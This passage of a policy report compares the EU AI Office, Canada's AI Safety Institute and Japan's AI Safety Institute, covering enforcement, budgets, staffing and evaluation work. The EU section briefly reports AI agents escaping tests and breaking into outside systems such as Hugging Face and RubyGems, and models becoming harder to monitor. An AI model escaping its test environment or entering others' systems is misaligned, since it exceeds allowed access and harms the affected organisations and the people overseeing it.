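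- a channel for companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model, which the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July 2026

Only the whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. An outside company, EQS Group, appears to supply the tool's software. These channels can bring the Office information it lacks the staff to look for, but someone must still read and investigate each report.

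The Commission has assembled a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support the Office and national authorities. By early August, it had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office used its new powers within about three weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had found the Office "very cooperative" before August and thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to be ready.

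Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked over 30 firms about copyright. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Companies must answer, and if one does not, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company.

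The requests followed incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned a possible recall (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had entered three outside organisations' systems.

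Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk wrote.

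By late November the Commission was still gathering information and had apparently announced no fine, recall or formal evaluation of a model under the Act. Four months is a short time for a case that could end in a large fine, but the questions sent in November were basic, and some concerned events in the summer.

The Office depends heavily on what companies report. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. More evaluators would not have solved that problem unless the Office also had people looking for incidents on their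 own initiative.

The law may limit the Office as much as its staffing does. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product's release, and these incidents happened during tests. The Commission told Soares that advanced-model providers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, considered this unsettled because the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market". If the courts adopted the narrower reading, the Office could be unable to order changes to a model that a company used only internally, even if it had excellent evaluators.

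### The Mythos test

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. EU officials wanted to know what Mythos could do, but the Office had no compulsory powers at the time.

By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times, but talks about Mythos were still at an early stage, according to Sharecast News (2026). OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the Commission was not ready to say who would use it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Regnier named the AI Office, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and DG CONNECT, including its cybersecurity directorate, as possible recipients.

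IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Pisonero Hernández reported that by June Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. ENISA supports the Office, but the offer does not show that the Office itself had tested the model.

On this evidence, the Office could not examine an important new model quickly. Lack of staff was probably not the main reason, since the delay came before anyone had a model to test. Regnier said that from August the Commission would make sure it received access if needed. Under the new powers, a company can no longer block access simply by refusing, although the dispute over unreleased models could matter again if a developer keeps another model like Mythos out of the EU. How fast the Office can complete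 an evaluation once it has access is still unknown.

### Contractors or staff

Contractors can bring skills that the Office would struggle to recruit. A biological evaluation may need virologists and software engineers for only a few months each, and few regulators could keep them all busy permanently. Subcontracting also widens the choice of people. The Office can hire only EU citizens, but SamuelK noted that the tender's rules on eligible countries did not apply to subcontractors. The tests contractors build for the Commission should also remain available after they leave.

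The arrangement took time to set up, however. Bidders were still looking for partners in August 2025, and Technopolis began work in January 2026. The delay matters less now that the Office can order evaluations under existing contracts, if the new danger fits one of the six lots and the budget has not run out.

A contractor can report that a model crossed a danger threshold, but the Commission has to decide whether the result justifies restricting the model. It must also defend that decision against a company that knows the model far better. The Office therefore needs people who can spot a weak experiment or a misleading answer without relying on the contractor that designed the test. In 2025 Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said of enforcement in general that regulators needed "real experts", and he named shortages of money and talent as main obstacles.

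Outside experts may also have views on how the Office should act. SaferAI belongs to the lot 1 consortium, and in July 2026 it joined other organisations in publicly urging the Commission to use its powers early and actively. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The advice is sensible for an office of this size and does not show that SaferAI's technical work is biased. A company facing a fine could still cite SaferAI's advocacy to question that work, and the Office would be in a stronger position if its own staff had checked the results.

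The stronger case is therefore for hiring more technical staff to work alongside the contractors. Since August the Office has mostly struggled to learn what happened inside companies, judge their answers and establish how far the law reaches. The tender's briefings and risk models help it judge the answers, but the tender does little for the other two problems. Benifei believes the Office already has the legal powers and wants the Commission to give it political backing, resources and technical expertise.

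The contracts for lots 1 and 5 end around the turn of 2029. Tests of AI models become outdated quickly, so by then the Office will need either staff who can revise them or money for another tender.

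## Canada: how C$50 million over five years is divided and spent

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has an office in the federal innovation department and relies on other organisations for most of its research. Justin Trudeau, then the prime minister, announced its funding in Montreal on 7 April 2024, nine days before his government presented its annual budget. The C$50 million (US$36 million) was about 2 per cent of a C$2.4 billion (US$1.7 billion) package for AI, which Hemmadi reported in *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute* (2024). Computing infrastructure got C$2 billion (US$1.4 billion) and AI adoption got C$350 million (US$252 million), according to *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, 2024).

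Trudeau also announced C$5.1 million (US$3.7 million) for a new commissioner's office to enforce the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Canada thus planned to separate enforcement from research and testing, whereas the EU gave all three to its AI Office. The bill was still stuck in a parliamentary committee when the institute opened on 12 November 2024.

The budget text, reproduced by Librarianship.ca, spreads the C$50 million over five years starting in 2024–25. Canada's federal financial year begins on 1 April, so the money should last until March 2029. More than seven months of the first year had passed when the institute opened. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) calls the C$50 million an "initial budget", so more funding could follow.

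### The three channels

| Channel | Arrangement | Work | Share of the C$50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's office | Part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Oversees the research agenda, coordinates policy and works with foreign institutes | No separate figure |
| CIFAR | Contribution agreement | Funds projects that researchers propose | C$27 million (US$19 million) |
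| National Research Council | Memorandum of understanding | Carries out projects that the government chooses | No separate figure |

The government awarded C$27 million, or 54 per cent of the institute's original C$50 million budget, to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, through the institute. CIFAR is a research charity that also coordinates Canada's older programme of support for AI research. It gave the C$27 million figure on the day the institute opened, in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), and again in January 2026, in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026).

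Under a contribution agreement, the government pays an outside organisation for an agreed purpose, and the recipient runs the programme and accounts for the money. CIFAR works closely with Canada's three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. According to *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024), part of the C$27 million helps pay for these institutes to hire staff scientists for safety research, so not all of it goes to competitive grants.

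The remaining C$23 million (US$17 million) has to cover both the office and the National Research Council, a federal agency with its own laboratories. Neither the government's launch announcement nor its later briefing notes show how the two divide the money. The council had worked on AI for more than 20 years before the institute opened, and it may pay some of the scientists from its own budget.

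Outside experts also advise on what to study. A research council with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the three AI institutes guides the CIFAR programme. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded Mila, chairs a government advisory group that works with the institute on research priorities, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. Bengio also leads one of the first ten projects that CIFAR funded. Canada's AI safety community is small, so the best-qualified advisers will probably often be strong candidates for grants too.

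### Spending so far

The launch announcement and briefing notes give only the five-year total, not a yearly breakdown. CIFAR's awards are the best public evidence of actual spending, though they cover only one of the three channels.

CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million (US$1.7 million) to 12 projects in 2025. Ten were one-year Catalyst Grants of C$100,000 (US$72,000) each, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. The other two were Solution Networks, which are larger, longer collaborations. If the C$2.4 million covers only these 12 projects, the two networks received C$1.4 million (US$1.0 million) between them.

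Two more rounds of grants followed in early 2026. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four grants for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. These grants are part of Canada's C$1 million contribution to an international programme led by the British institute. In March, CIFAR gave more than C$1 million (US$720,000) to eight projects on the social side of AI safety, according to *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026).

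| Announced | Type of award | Projects | Amount per project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst Grants | 10 | C$100,000 (US$72,000) for one year | C$1.0 million (US$720,000) |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | About C$700,000 (US$504,000), by subtraction | About C$1.4 million (US$1.0 million) |
| February 2026 | Alignment grants | 4 | C$165,000 (US$119,000) for one year | C$660,000 (US$475,000) |
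| March 2026 | Sociotechnical projects | 8 | More than C$125,000 (US$90,000) on average | More than C$1.0 million (US$720,000) |
| All rounds | | 24 | | About C$4.1 million (US$2.9 million) |

By the end of March 2026, two of the five financial years had ended, and CIFAR had announced awards worth about 15 per cent of its C$27 million. Spending the money evenly would have used 40 per cent by then, or C$10.8 million (US$7.8 million). The 15 per cent estimate assumes that the eight projects of March 2026 are funded from the institute's money; without them, the share is about 11 per cent.

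CIFAR has spent more than the awards total, because the programme also has running costs and pays towards the staff scientists. CIFAR may also have made awards that it did not announce in these four rounds. Still, the gap is large, and much of it is due to a slow start, as CIFAR announced its first grants in June 2025, after the first financial year had ended.

### Staff and grant-funded researchers

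The government has published budgets and project lists for the institute, but its main public documents don't give a staff number. In November 2024, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, mentioned only "a dedicated office". The department's *Question Period Note* (2025) described the office the same way a year later.

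The budget sets a rough upper limit on how many staff the institute can pay. The C$23 million left after CIFAR's share averages C$4.6 million (US$3.3 million) a year. If an employee costs C$150,000 (US$108,000) a year, an assumed figure rather than a published one, that would pay for about 30 people across the office and the National Research Council, with nothing left for computing, travel or contracts. The institute therefore probably pays fewer people than that, though staff on other budgets could raise the total.

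Many more people work on the institute's projects than in its office. Each Catalyst Grant supports up to two postdoctoral researchers, so the ten grants paid for at most 20. CIFAR counted more than 55 experts across the 12 projects of 2025. That figure presumably includes professors whose universities pay their salaries, so it is not comparable with the staff totals of the British institute or the EU AI Office.

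### What the researchers study

The first ten projects deal with misinformation, the safety of AI in real-world use and ways to make models follow human values. Bengio's project examines the hidden reasons behind the decisions of large language models, according to CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). Another project, CIPHER, is building a tool that helps civil society organisations detect and counter coordinated disinformation campaigns and keeps a person involved in its decisions.

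One of the two Solution Networks works on AI-generated evidence in the courts. A convincing deepfake recording could send an innocent person to prison or let a guilty one cast doubt on real evidence. The other network studies dialect bias, which makes AI systems work less well for people who speak or write a less common form of a language.

The four alignment projects are more technical:

- Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour, to look for provable limits on what AI agents can do when several of them interact.
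- Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is testing whether more training can reliably correct a model that misbehaves after release, or whether developers need stronger safeguards.
- Yonatan Kahn, also of the University of Toronto, trains models on simulated data from particle physics. The researchers know the laws that produced the data, so they can check whether a model has learned those laws or only surface patterns.
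- Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is adapting statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often a model fails when failures are too uncommon for ordinary tests to find.

Jiang's project addresses a basic weakness of evaluations, which is that they can miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. A test of 10,000 prompts has only about a 1 per cent chance of catching one. If the test finds none, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. With millions of users, the model would still produce dangerous answers regularly.

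The subjects reflect a choice CIFAR made at the start. Elissa Strome, who directs its national AI programme, told Hemmadi in November 2024 that bias and AI-generated disinformation needed urgent work, but that the institute "can't ignore" the possible threat of AI to human survival. Most projects since then have dealt with present harms, and the alignment grants are the clearest exception.

### Tests and published guidance

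The National Research Council had started 13 projects for the institute by late 2025. Their subjects include deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. The 2025 briefing note lists these subjects but not the projects' costs or results, so it is hard to tell how much the council has produced.

Canada has tested models mainly with other governments. In Paris in February 2025, it helped publish joint test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools. It has also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual tests led by Singapore and Britain. These languages make good use of Canada's large immigrant communities. Multilingual testing is useful because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language for which the developer had less training data.

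The Vector Institute separately studied the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models from different developers. CIFAR lists the study among its programme's highlights for 2025. The comparison helps organisations choose between models, but developers did not have to pass it before releasing a product.

The institute also has an agreement with Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of large language models, to work together on safety research and testing. The briefing note gives no timetable for tests and does not specify whether the institute will see models before their release. Canada has a similar agreement with the Australian government to cooperate on AI safety. The two countries led work on the research agenda on synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered) that the International Network published in July 2025.

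The institute later issued guidance under its own name in its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after the institute opened. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the post sets out good practice for reporting evaluations. The subject suits a body with limited access to models, because better reporting helps outsiders judge tests they cannot repeat.

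### The second C$50 million

The government again promised the institute C$50 million on 4 June 2026, in its national strategy "AI for All". Several details suggest that this is new funding rather than a second announcement of the C$50 million from 2024.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, says the government "will invest" the money to "expand the capabilities" of the institute. The strategy does not link this promise to an earlier budget, though it does so for at least some earlier commitments. For example, it attributes C$50 million over five years for a government job-search website to Budget 2025.

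The published totals also suggest that the institute's C$50 million is new money. *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (iPhone in Canada, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, lists the strategy's measures and puts the new spending at about C$2.86 billion (US$2.1 billion). The listed items add up to exactly that sum if the C$50 million is included and a C$1.75 billion venture capital measure, which the site marks as previously announced, is excluded. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) also lists the C$50 million among the strategy's pledges.

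The second C$50 million is very probably new money. The government had already committed C$27 million of the 2024 money to CIFAR and was using the rest for the office and the National Research Council, so it could not also fund an expansion of this size from that money. The total promised since 2024 would then be C$100 million (US$72 million).

A budget table or spending estimate with a separate line for the expansion would settle the question. *Chapter 5* (Government of Canada, 2026), the safety and sovereignty chapter of the November 2026 budget, mentions the safe and responsible use of AI. The institute is not in the chapter's opening list of new measures, but that list is only a selection.

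The strategy does not say what period the institute's second C$50 million covers, so this is less certain than whether the money is new. AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an unofficial summary, describes the strategy's total new federal investment as running over five years, though it puts that total at roughly C$2 billion (US$1.4 billion), well below the other estimate. If the institute's second C$50 million also runs for five years from 2026–27, it would overlap with the first for three years. The institute's budget would then average C$20 million (US$14 million) a year during the overlap, which ends in March 2029, and C$10 million (US$7.2 million) a year for the two years after that.

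The government wants the institute to use the money to track new risks, do more technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The press release for the strategy singles out the evaluations (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). This is a change of emphasis for the institute, which has put more than half of its first budget into research grants. The strategy also includes a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, which could create more demand for testing, though the government has not assigned the scheme to the institute.

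The increase came when ministers were more interested in the economic benefits of AI. CKPG Today reported in June 2025 that the government planned to put AI's economic potential first at that month's G7 summit. The 2026 strategy is also mostly about business adoption, computing and jobs. The institute's share of the strategy's new spending, as counted by the website iPhone in Canada, is just under 2 per cent, about the same as its share of the 2024 package.

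### Grants and urgent testing

Grants suit Canada, which the government says has 10 per cent of the world's top-tier AI researchers. Many of them already work at universities and the three AI institutes, and a grant lets them study safety without leaving their jobs. Grants are also cheap. The highest salary the British institute offers below senior level would pay for more than two and a half Catalyst Grants, each of which can support two researchers for a year. Universities cover much of the remaining cost, including laboratories and the salaries of senior staff.

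The CIFAR programme can also draw on fields that a small government testing team would struggle to cover. Its co-directors are Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist, and Catherine Régis, a specialist in health law. Régis told Research Money, a Canadian publication on research policy, that they wanted to build "a research community around AI safety in Canada". Questions such as how courts should handle deepfakes or how to measure very rare failures take years to answer, and the answers will still be useful when today's models are obsolete.

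The same arrangement is poorly suited to urgent work. The first grants came nearly seven months after the institute opened, and each project then had a year to run. A developer that offers access to an unreleased model may want an answer within weeks. The testers need secure systems and tests that are ready to run, and they may have to keep the results confidential. Postdoctoral researchers have their own projects to finish and need publications for their careers. The government cannot easily redirect them, since CIFAR runs its programme independently.

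In November 2024, an unnamed senior official told Hemmadi that Ottawa had yet to decide whether to seek access to models before release. In the summer of 2026, the institute's web page still mentioned only joint testing with foreign partners, and no tests of unreleased models. The institute has no announced power to demand access, and in the strategy the government promises only to "proactively work with" advanced AI companies, which leaves the companies to decide whether to grant it.

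Canada may not need to test every model itself. Leading AI companies have pressed the institutes to cooperate so that companies do not have to submit their models to each one. Melika Carroll, then head of global government affairs at Cohere, argued in 2024 that governments could reduce duplication by recognising each other's assessments. She also wanted the institute to concentrate on customers' concerns, such as privacy, security and bias, because start-ups have little time and money for testing. Cohere has an interest in fewer tests, but the argument about duplication is sound if the other institutes share their results promptly and test for the risks that concern Canada.

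A domestic team would still be valuable for Cohere's models, for systems the Canadian government uses, and for cases where foreign partners cannot share what they know. The office and the National Research Council are better placed than CIFAR to run it, because the government can set their priorities directly. How the government divides the second C$50 million will therefore matter more than the total. If CIFAR again receives 54 per cent and the money is spread over five years, the other two channels will gain C$4.6 million a year, enough for about 30 more people at the assumed C$150,000 each, before any spending on computers. If all of it goes to in-house testing, it would pay for about 65 people on the same assumptions.

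## Japan: from 31 staff and ¥380 million to a planned expansion

Japan's AI Safety Institute spent its first two years as a small unit that mostly wrote guidance for companies. Since December 2025 the government has been trying to turn it into a body that can test advanced models itself. The Cabinet Office's draft plan of 7 April 2026 listed 31 staff and ¥380 million ($2.5 million) for the institute from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. It also set out ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) to strengthen the institute from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026.

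### One-off money

The new sum is about 23 times the old one, but supplementary money may not recur, so the ratio may overstate the institute's lasting growth. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) manages at least part of the work. METI's project plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), runs only to March 2027.

Part of the money goes to other organisations. Under METI's plan, the Cabinet Office transfers funds to METI, which passes them to the institute's host agency as an operating grant. The agency pays private companies to carry out surveys and build tools and datasets. The Cabinet Office also plans to pay the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research organisation, to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. Neither plan specifies how much each recipient would get.

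The ¥8.8 billion may combine two programmes, so the amount for the institute's own programme may be smaller. It comes from a ¥34.1 billion ($227 million) item for AI in the Cabinet Office's *令和７年度補正予算(案)の概要* (2025). In a breakdown of the same budget by policy, the Cabinet Office lists strengthening the institute separately from new safety rules for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. But the April plan calls the ¥8.8 billion a total and includes the robot research in it.

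The institute probably cost more than ¥380 million before the expansion, because RIKEN and the host agency may pay much of the salaries of the staff they share with it.

Assuming each employee costs ¥15 million ($100,000) a year, 60 people would cost ¥900 million ($6.0 million) a year and 200 people would cost ¥3 billion ($20 million). The ¥8.8 billion could cover 200 people for almost three years, but the government has assigned it mainly to tools, datasets and research, and permanent staff need funding every year.

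Japan's regular AI budget for fiscal 2025 included only ¥600 million ($4.0 million) for AI safety and security across all ministries. For fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office requested a new ¥680 million ($4.5 million) item for work by the institute and related bodies on the security of AI agents, according to its summary of the requests, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*.

The ¥680 million request does not appear in the Cabinet Office's later budget summary, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. AI governance as a whole received ¥1.1 billion ($7.3 million), of which about ¥800 million ($5.3 million) went to research on the transparency of generative models and ¥100 million ($670,000) to studies under Japan's AI law. That left about ¥200 million ($1.3 million), which is too little to cover the request.

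The government probably moved the work on AI agents into the supplementary budget, since METI described its project as bringing the institute's expansion forward and half of that project deals with agents. The ¥1.1 billion total also leaves out programmes whose AI spending the government could not separate out, so the host agency's general grant may include some regular funding for the institute.

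### A small secretariat with many partners

The institute's secretariat is part of the IPA, a government agency formerly called the Information-technology Promotion Agency and renamed the Innovation Platform Agency by July 2026. In a presentation that month, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) said that 12 ministries and agencies and five related bodies take part in the institute. The ministries include those for health, agriculture and defence.

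The IPA is one of the five related bodies. The other four, AIST, RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), have signed partnership agreements to do joint research with the institute and advise it. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director reviews its projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

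This structure gives a small secretariat access to several large laboratories, but it slows the work. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose members have different rules and computer environments for handling information, and says the layers of governance made it hard to respond quickly. The problem would be worse if a developer offered access to a secret, unreleased model, because the institute would first have to decide who could see it and on which computers. The Cabinet Office plans to use Japan's security-clearance system to protect sensitive information.

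Between March and July 2026, the institute reduced its six teams to three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Its organisation chart no longer includes the teams for frameworks, technology, standards and the use of AI. The change fits the plan to do more testing, but the chart does not show how many people work in each team.

In mid-February 2026 the government began asking ministries to lend staff to the institute. It provisionally sought 13 secondees for one to two years each, starting between April and July.

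| Work | Secondees |
|---|---|
| Planning, accounts, contracts, personnel and outside relations | 3 |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Safety guidelines for fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education; data quality; certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Surveys of how people and companies use AI, including improper uses | 1 |

The Cabinet Office intended these jobs for mid-level officials, most of whom would write guidelines, manage contracts or deal with other organisations. They could free the institute's technical staff from such tasks, but the institute would have to recruit most of the people who build and run tests.

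### Targets of 60, 100 and 200 staff

The government and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) have set several staff targets since December 2025.

| Date | Who set it | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cabinet, in the first AI Basic Plan | About double the existing staff | "Immediately" |
| 19 December 2025 | LDP committee | 60, as a first step | As soon as possible |
| 19 December 2025 | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi | 200, on a par with Britain | None |
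| April 2026 | Cabinet Office, in a draft roadmap | 60, then 100 | Fiscal 2026 for 60; fiscal 2028 for 100 |

The first two targets are practically the same. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the draft Basic Plan started from a staff of roughly 30. Takaichi's target of 200 is much harder to reconcile with the roadmap, which ends in March 2029 with 100 staff. The Cabinet Office repeated her instruction in the same April document but set no date for reaching 200.

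The institute needs 29 more people to reach 60. If all 13 secondees arrived and nobody left, it would still have to recruit 16. The Cabinet Office wrote in April that the institute was hiring AI specialists, mainly researchers.

The latest available headcount is from March 2026, when the Japan AI Safety Institute reported about 30 full-time and part-time staff. Its July presentation includes no total, so it is unclear how close the institute was to 60 in late 2026. Takaichi promised on 10 July to strengthen the institute's staffing and functions, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), but did not give a headcount either.

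Thirty researchers and engineers from Japan and South Korea attended the institute's first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart on 8 and 9 October, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. This figure is the workshop's attendance, not the size of the Japanese institute's staff.

The institute could reach 60 staff by giving second posts to more people at RIKEN or the IPA, so an announcement that it had reached that number might not mean it had 60 full-time staff. The LDP committee seems to have seen this risk, since it asked for an organisation that included full-time, on-site staff.

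### What the institute has produced

The Cabinet Office found that limited staff and money had left the institute producing only guides for companies. The institute lacked the research capacity to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. Its foreign counterparts had dedicated test environments and computing power, and they examined advanced models before release.

The institute's main products since early 2025 support much of this criticism:

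| Date | Product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Activity Map on AI Safety | Shows the tasks involved in AI safety and how they relate |
| March 2025 | Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety, version 1.10 | Tells companies what to check, now including systems that handle more than text |
| March 2025 | Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety, version 1.10 | Explains how to attack one's own system to find weaknesses |
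| March 2025 | Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems | Summarises attacks described in research papers |
| September 2025 | AI safety evaluation environment | Provides free software and test data |
| October 2025 | Report on the influence of AI systems on society | Gives concrete examples of harm as a basis for designing tests |
| December 2025 | Data Quality Management Guidebook, version 1.01 | Helps organisations check the data behind their AI |
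| January 2026 | AI Incident Response Approach Book | Describes how to limit damage when an AI system fails |
| March 2026 | Two guides for chief AI officers | Explain how a company can set up and run this post |

The institute and METI also jointly run the study group behind the government's AI Guidelines for Business. Version 1.2 of the guidelines appeared in March 2026.

The institute has mostly produced guides, and the main exception is its evaluation environment, which is software. Before it was available, a company that wanted to follow the institute's advice had to turn general principles into test questions itself, which took expertise and much trial and error. The software includes questions and data based on the two main guides, and companies can change the source code to suit their own products. In October 2025 about ten companies joined a task force to compare the software with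 their own needs, and the institute planned to use their comments to improve it from fiscal 2026.

Other organisations built some of the work the institute published. According to the Cabinet Office, contractors including the electronics company NEC developed a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful information, and the institute released it under its own name. The tool is very probably the evaluation environment. The NII created a dataset to make the output of Japanese-language models safer, and the institute supplied it to other countries, also under its own name.

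Using partners or contractors is sensible for an institute of 30 people, but the Cabinet Office complained that the institute used the results of national laboratories without being able to direct their research. The institute also lacked staff for work that the government may not want to leave to a contractor. For example, it had not examined models for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer users' opinions, or backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that someone can trigger later.

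The Cabinet Office had reasons to stress the institute's weaknesses, because it was arguing for a larger institute and studying whether to take formal responsibility for it. But the institute's own annual report also suggests similar weaknesses. It describes no evaluation of a named commercial model apart from joint tests with other countries, and it says that limits on civil-service pay and conditions make recruitment difficult.

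The verdict leaves out some useful work. Members of the institute's standards team act as secretaries in the international committee on AI standards, and others chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese standards, JIS Q 42005 and 42006. More than 30 organisations belong to the institute's working groups on robotics, health care, data quality and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard). A small institute can do this work well because it requires little computing power and no access to secret models, but the government cannot use it to find out whether a new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

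### What the ¥8.8 billion should add

The Cabinet Office wants the institute to develop its own evaluation tools and to cover security as well as safety. It lists four uses for the money:

- methods for checking the safety of Japanese-language output, which companies could then use
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents
- research by AIST on robots that work with people, leading to guidelines and proposals for international standards
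- a study of how to evaluate advanced models, agents and physical AI before release, including preparations for a dedicated test environment

The Cabinet Office's summary of the programme includes providing a test environment and computing power, but the last item in the detailed list covers only a study and steps towards the environment. Under the roadmap, the institute is to build the environment first and then evaluate models, with tests on chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement.

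METI's targets for its project are more precise. By March 2027, the IPA should publish one guide for developing and using the latest AI systems, one tool for assessing their particular risks, three datasets and one evaluation program. METI also wants a scheme for certifying AI systems as safe. These targets are modest for a project that METI calls a fundamental strengthening of the institute, though METI does not state how much of the ¥8.8 billion will go to the project.

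The datasets will contain two sets of similar questions and answers, one for training a model and one for testing it. A model that trains on the first set and does well on the second has probably learned more than a list of approved answers. The questions may cover bias, false information, data leaks, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and specialised fields such as law and health care.

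METI intends to publish the datasets so that many companies can use them. But developers can train their models on published questions, so Japan would also need private ones, like those the EU AI Office has ordered, to certify products or judge whether a model is dangerous.

The institute will need developers' cooperation to evaluate misuse. The Cabinet Office expects it to start with new products from companies that have signed a memorandum of cooperation and to move from language models to agents and physical AI. Anthropic signed a memorandum on 29 October 2025, which mainly covers sharing information about evaluations, developing tests and exchanging views on future technology. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention a right to test models before release.

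In comments collected by the Cabinet Office in March 2026, outside advisers warned that the institute could take on too much and called for priorities that matched its resources and timetable. The roadmap still covers guidelines for several industries, certification, international standards, information on AI incidents and tests of weapons risks. With 60 people, many of them part-time or on loan, the institute would probably have to leave some of this work to its partners or do it much later.

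### The ruling party's proposals

The LDP committee wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate their models before release. It also wanted a stronger cybersecurity team, as set out in the LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). The government has acted on some of the committee's proposals more than others.

| Proposal | Government response |
|---|---|
| Increase the staff to 60 | Accepted as the target for fiscal 2026 |
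| Have every ministry send secondees, and those in digital policy send several | Partly accepted, with a request for 13 secondees |
| Allow pay above civil-service scales | Accepted in principle; METI and the IPA were to revise the pay rules in 2026 |
| Provide stable operating grants from the Cabinet Office and METI | Still under study in April 2026 |
| Make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for the institute's work | Still under study in April 2026; requires a change in the law |

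The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, written in early 2026, gave METI and the IPA the task of adjusting the salary system so that the institute could offer high and flexible annual pay. At the end of March, the institute was still describing civil-service limits as an obstacle. The documents from March to July do not give a new salary scale or confirm that the IPA has begun to use one.

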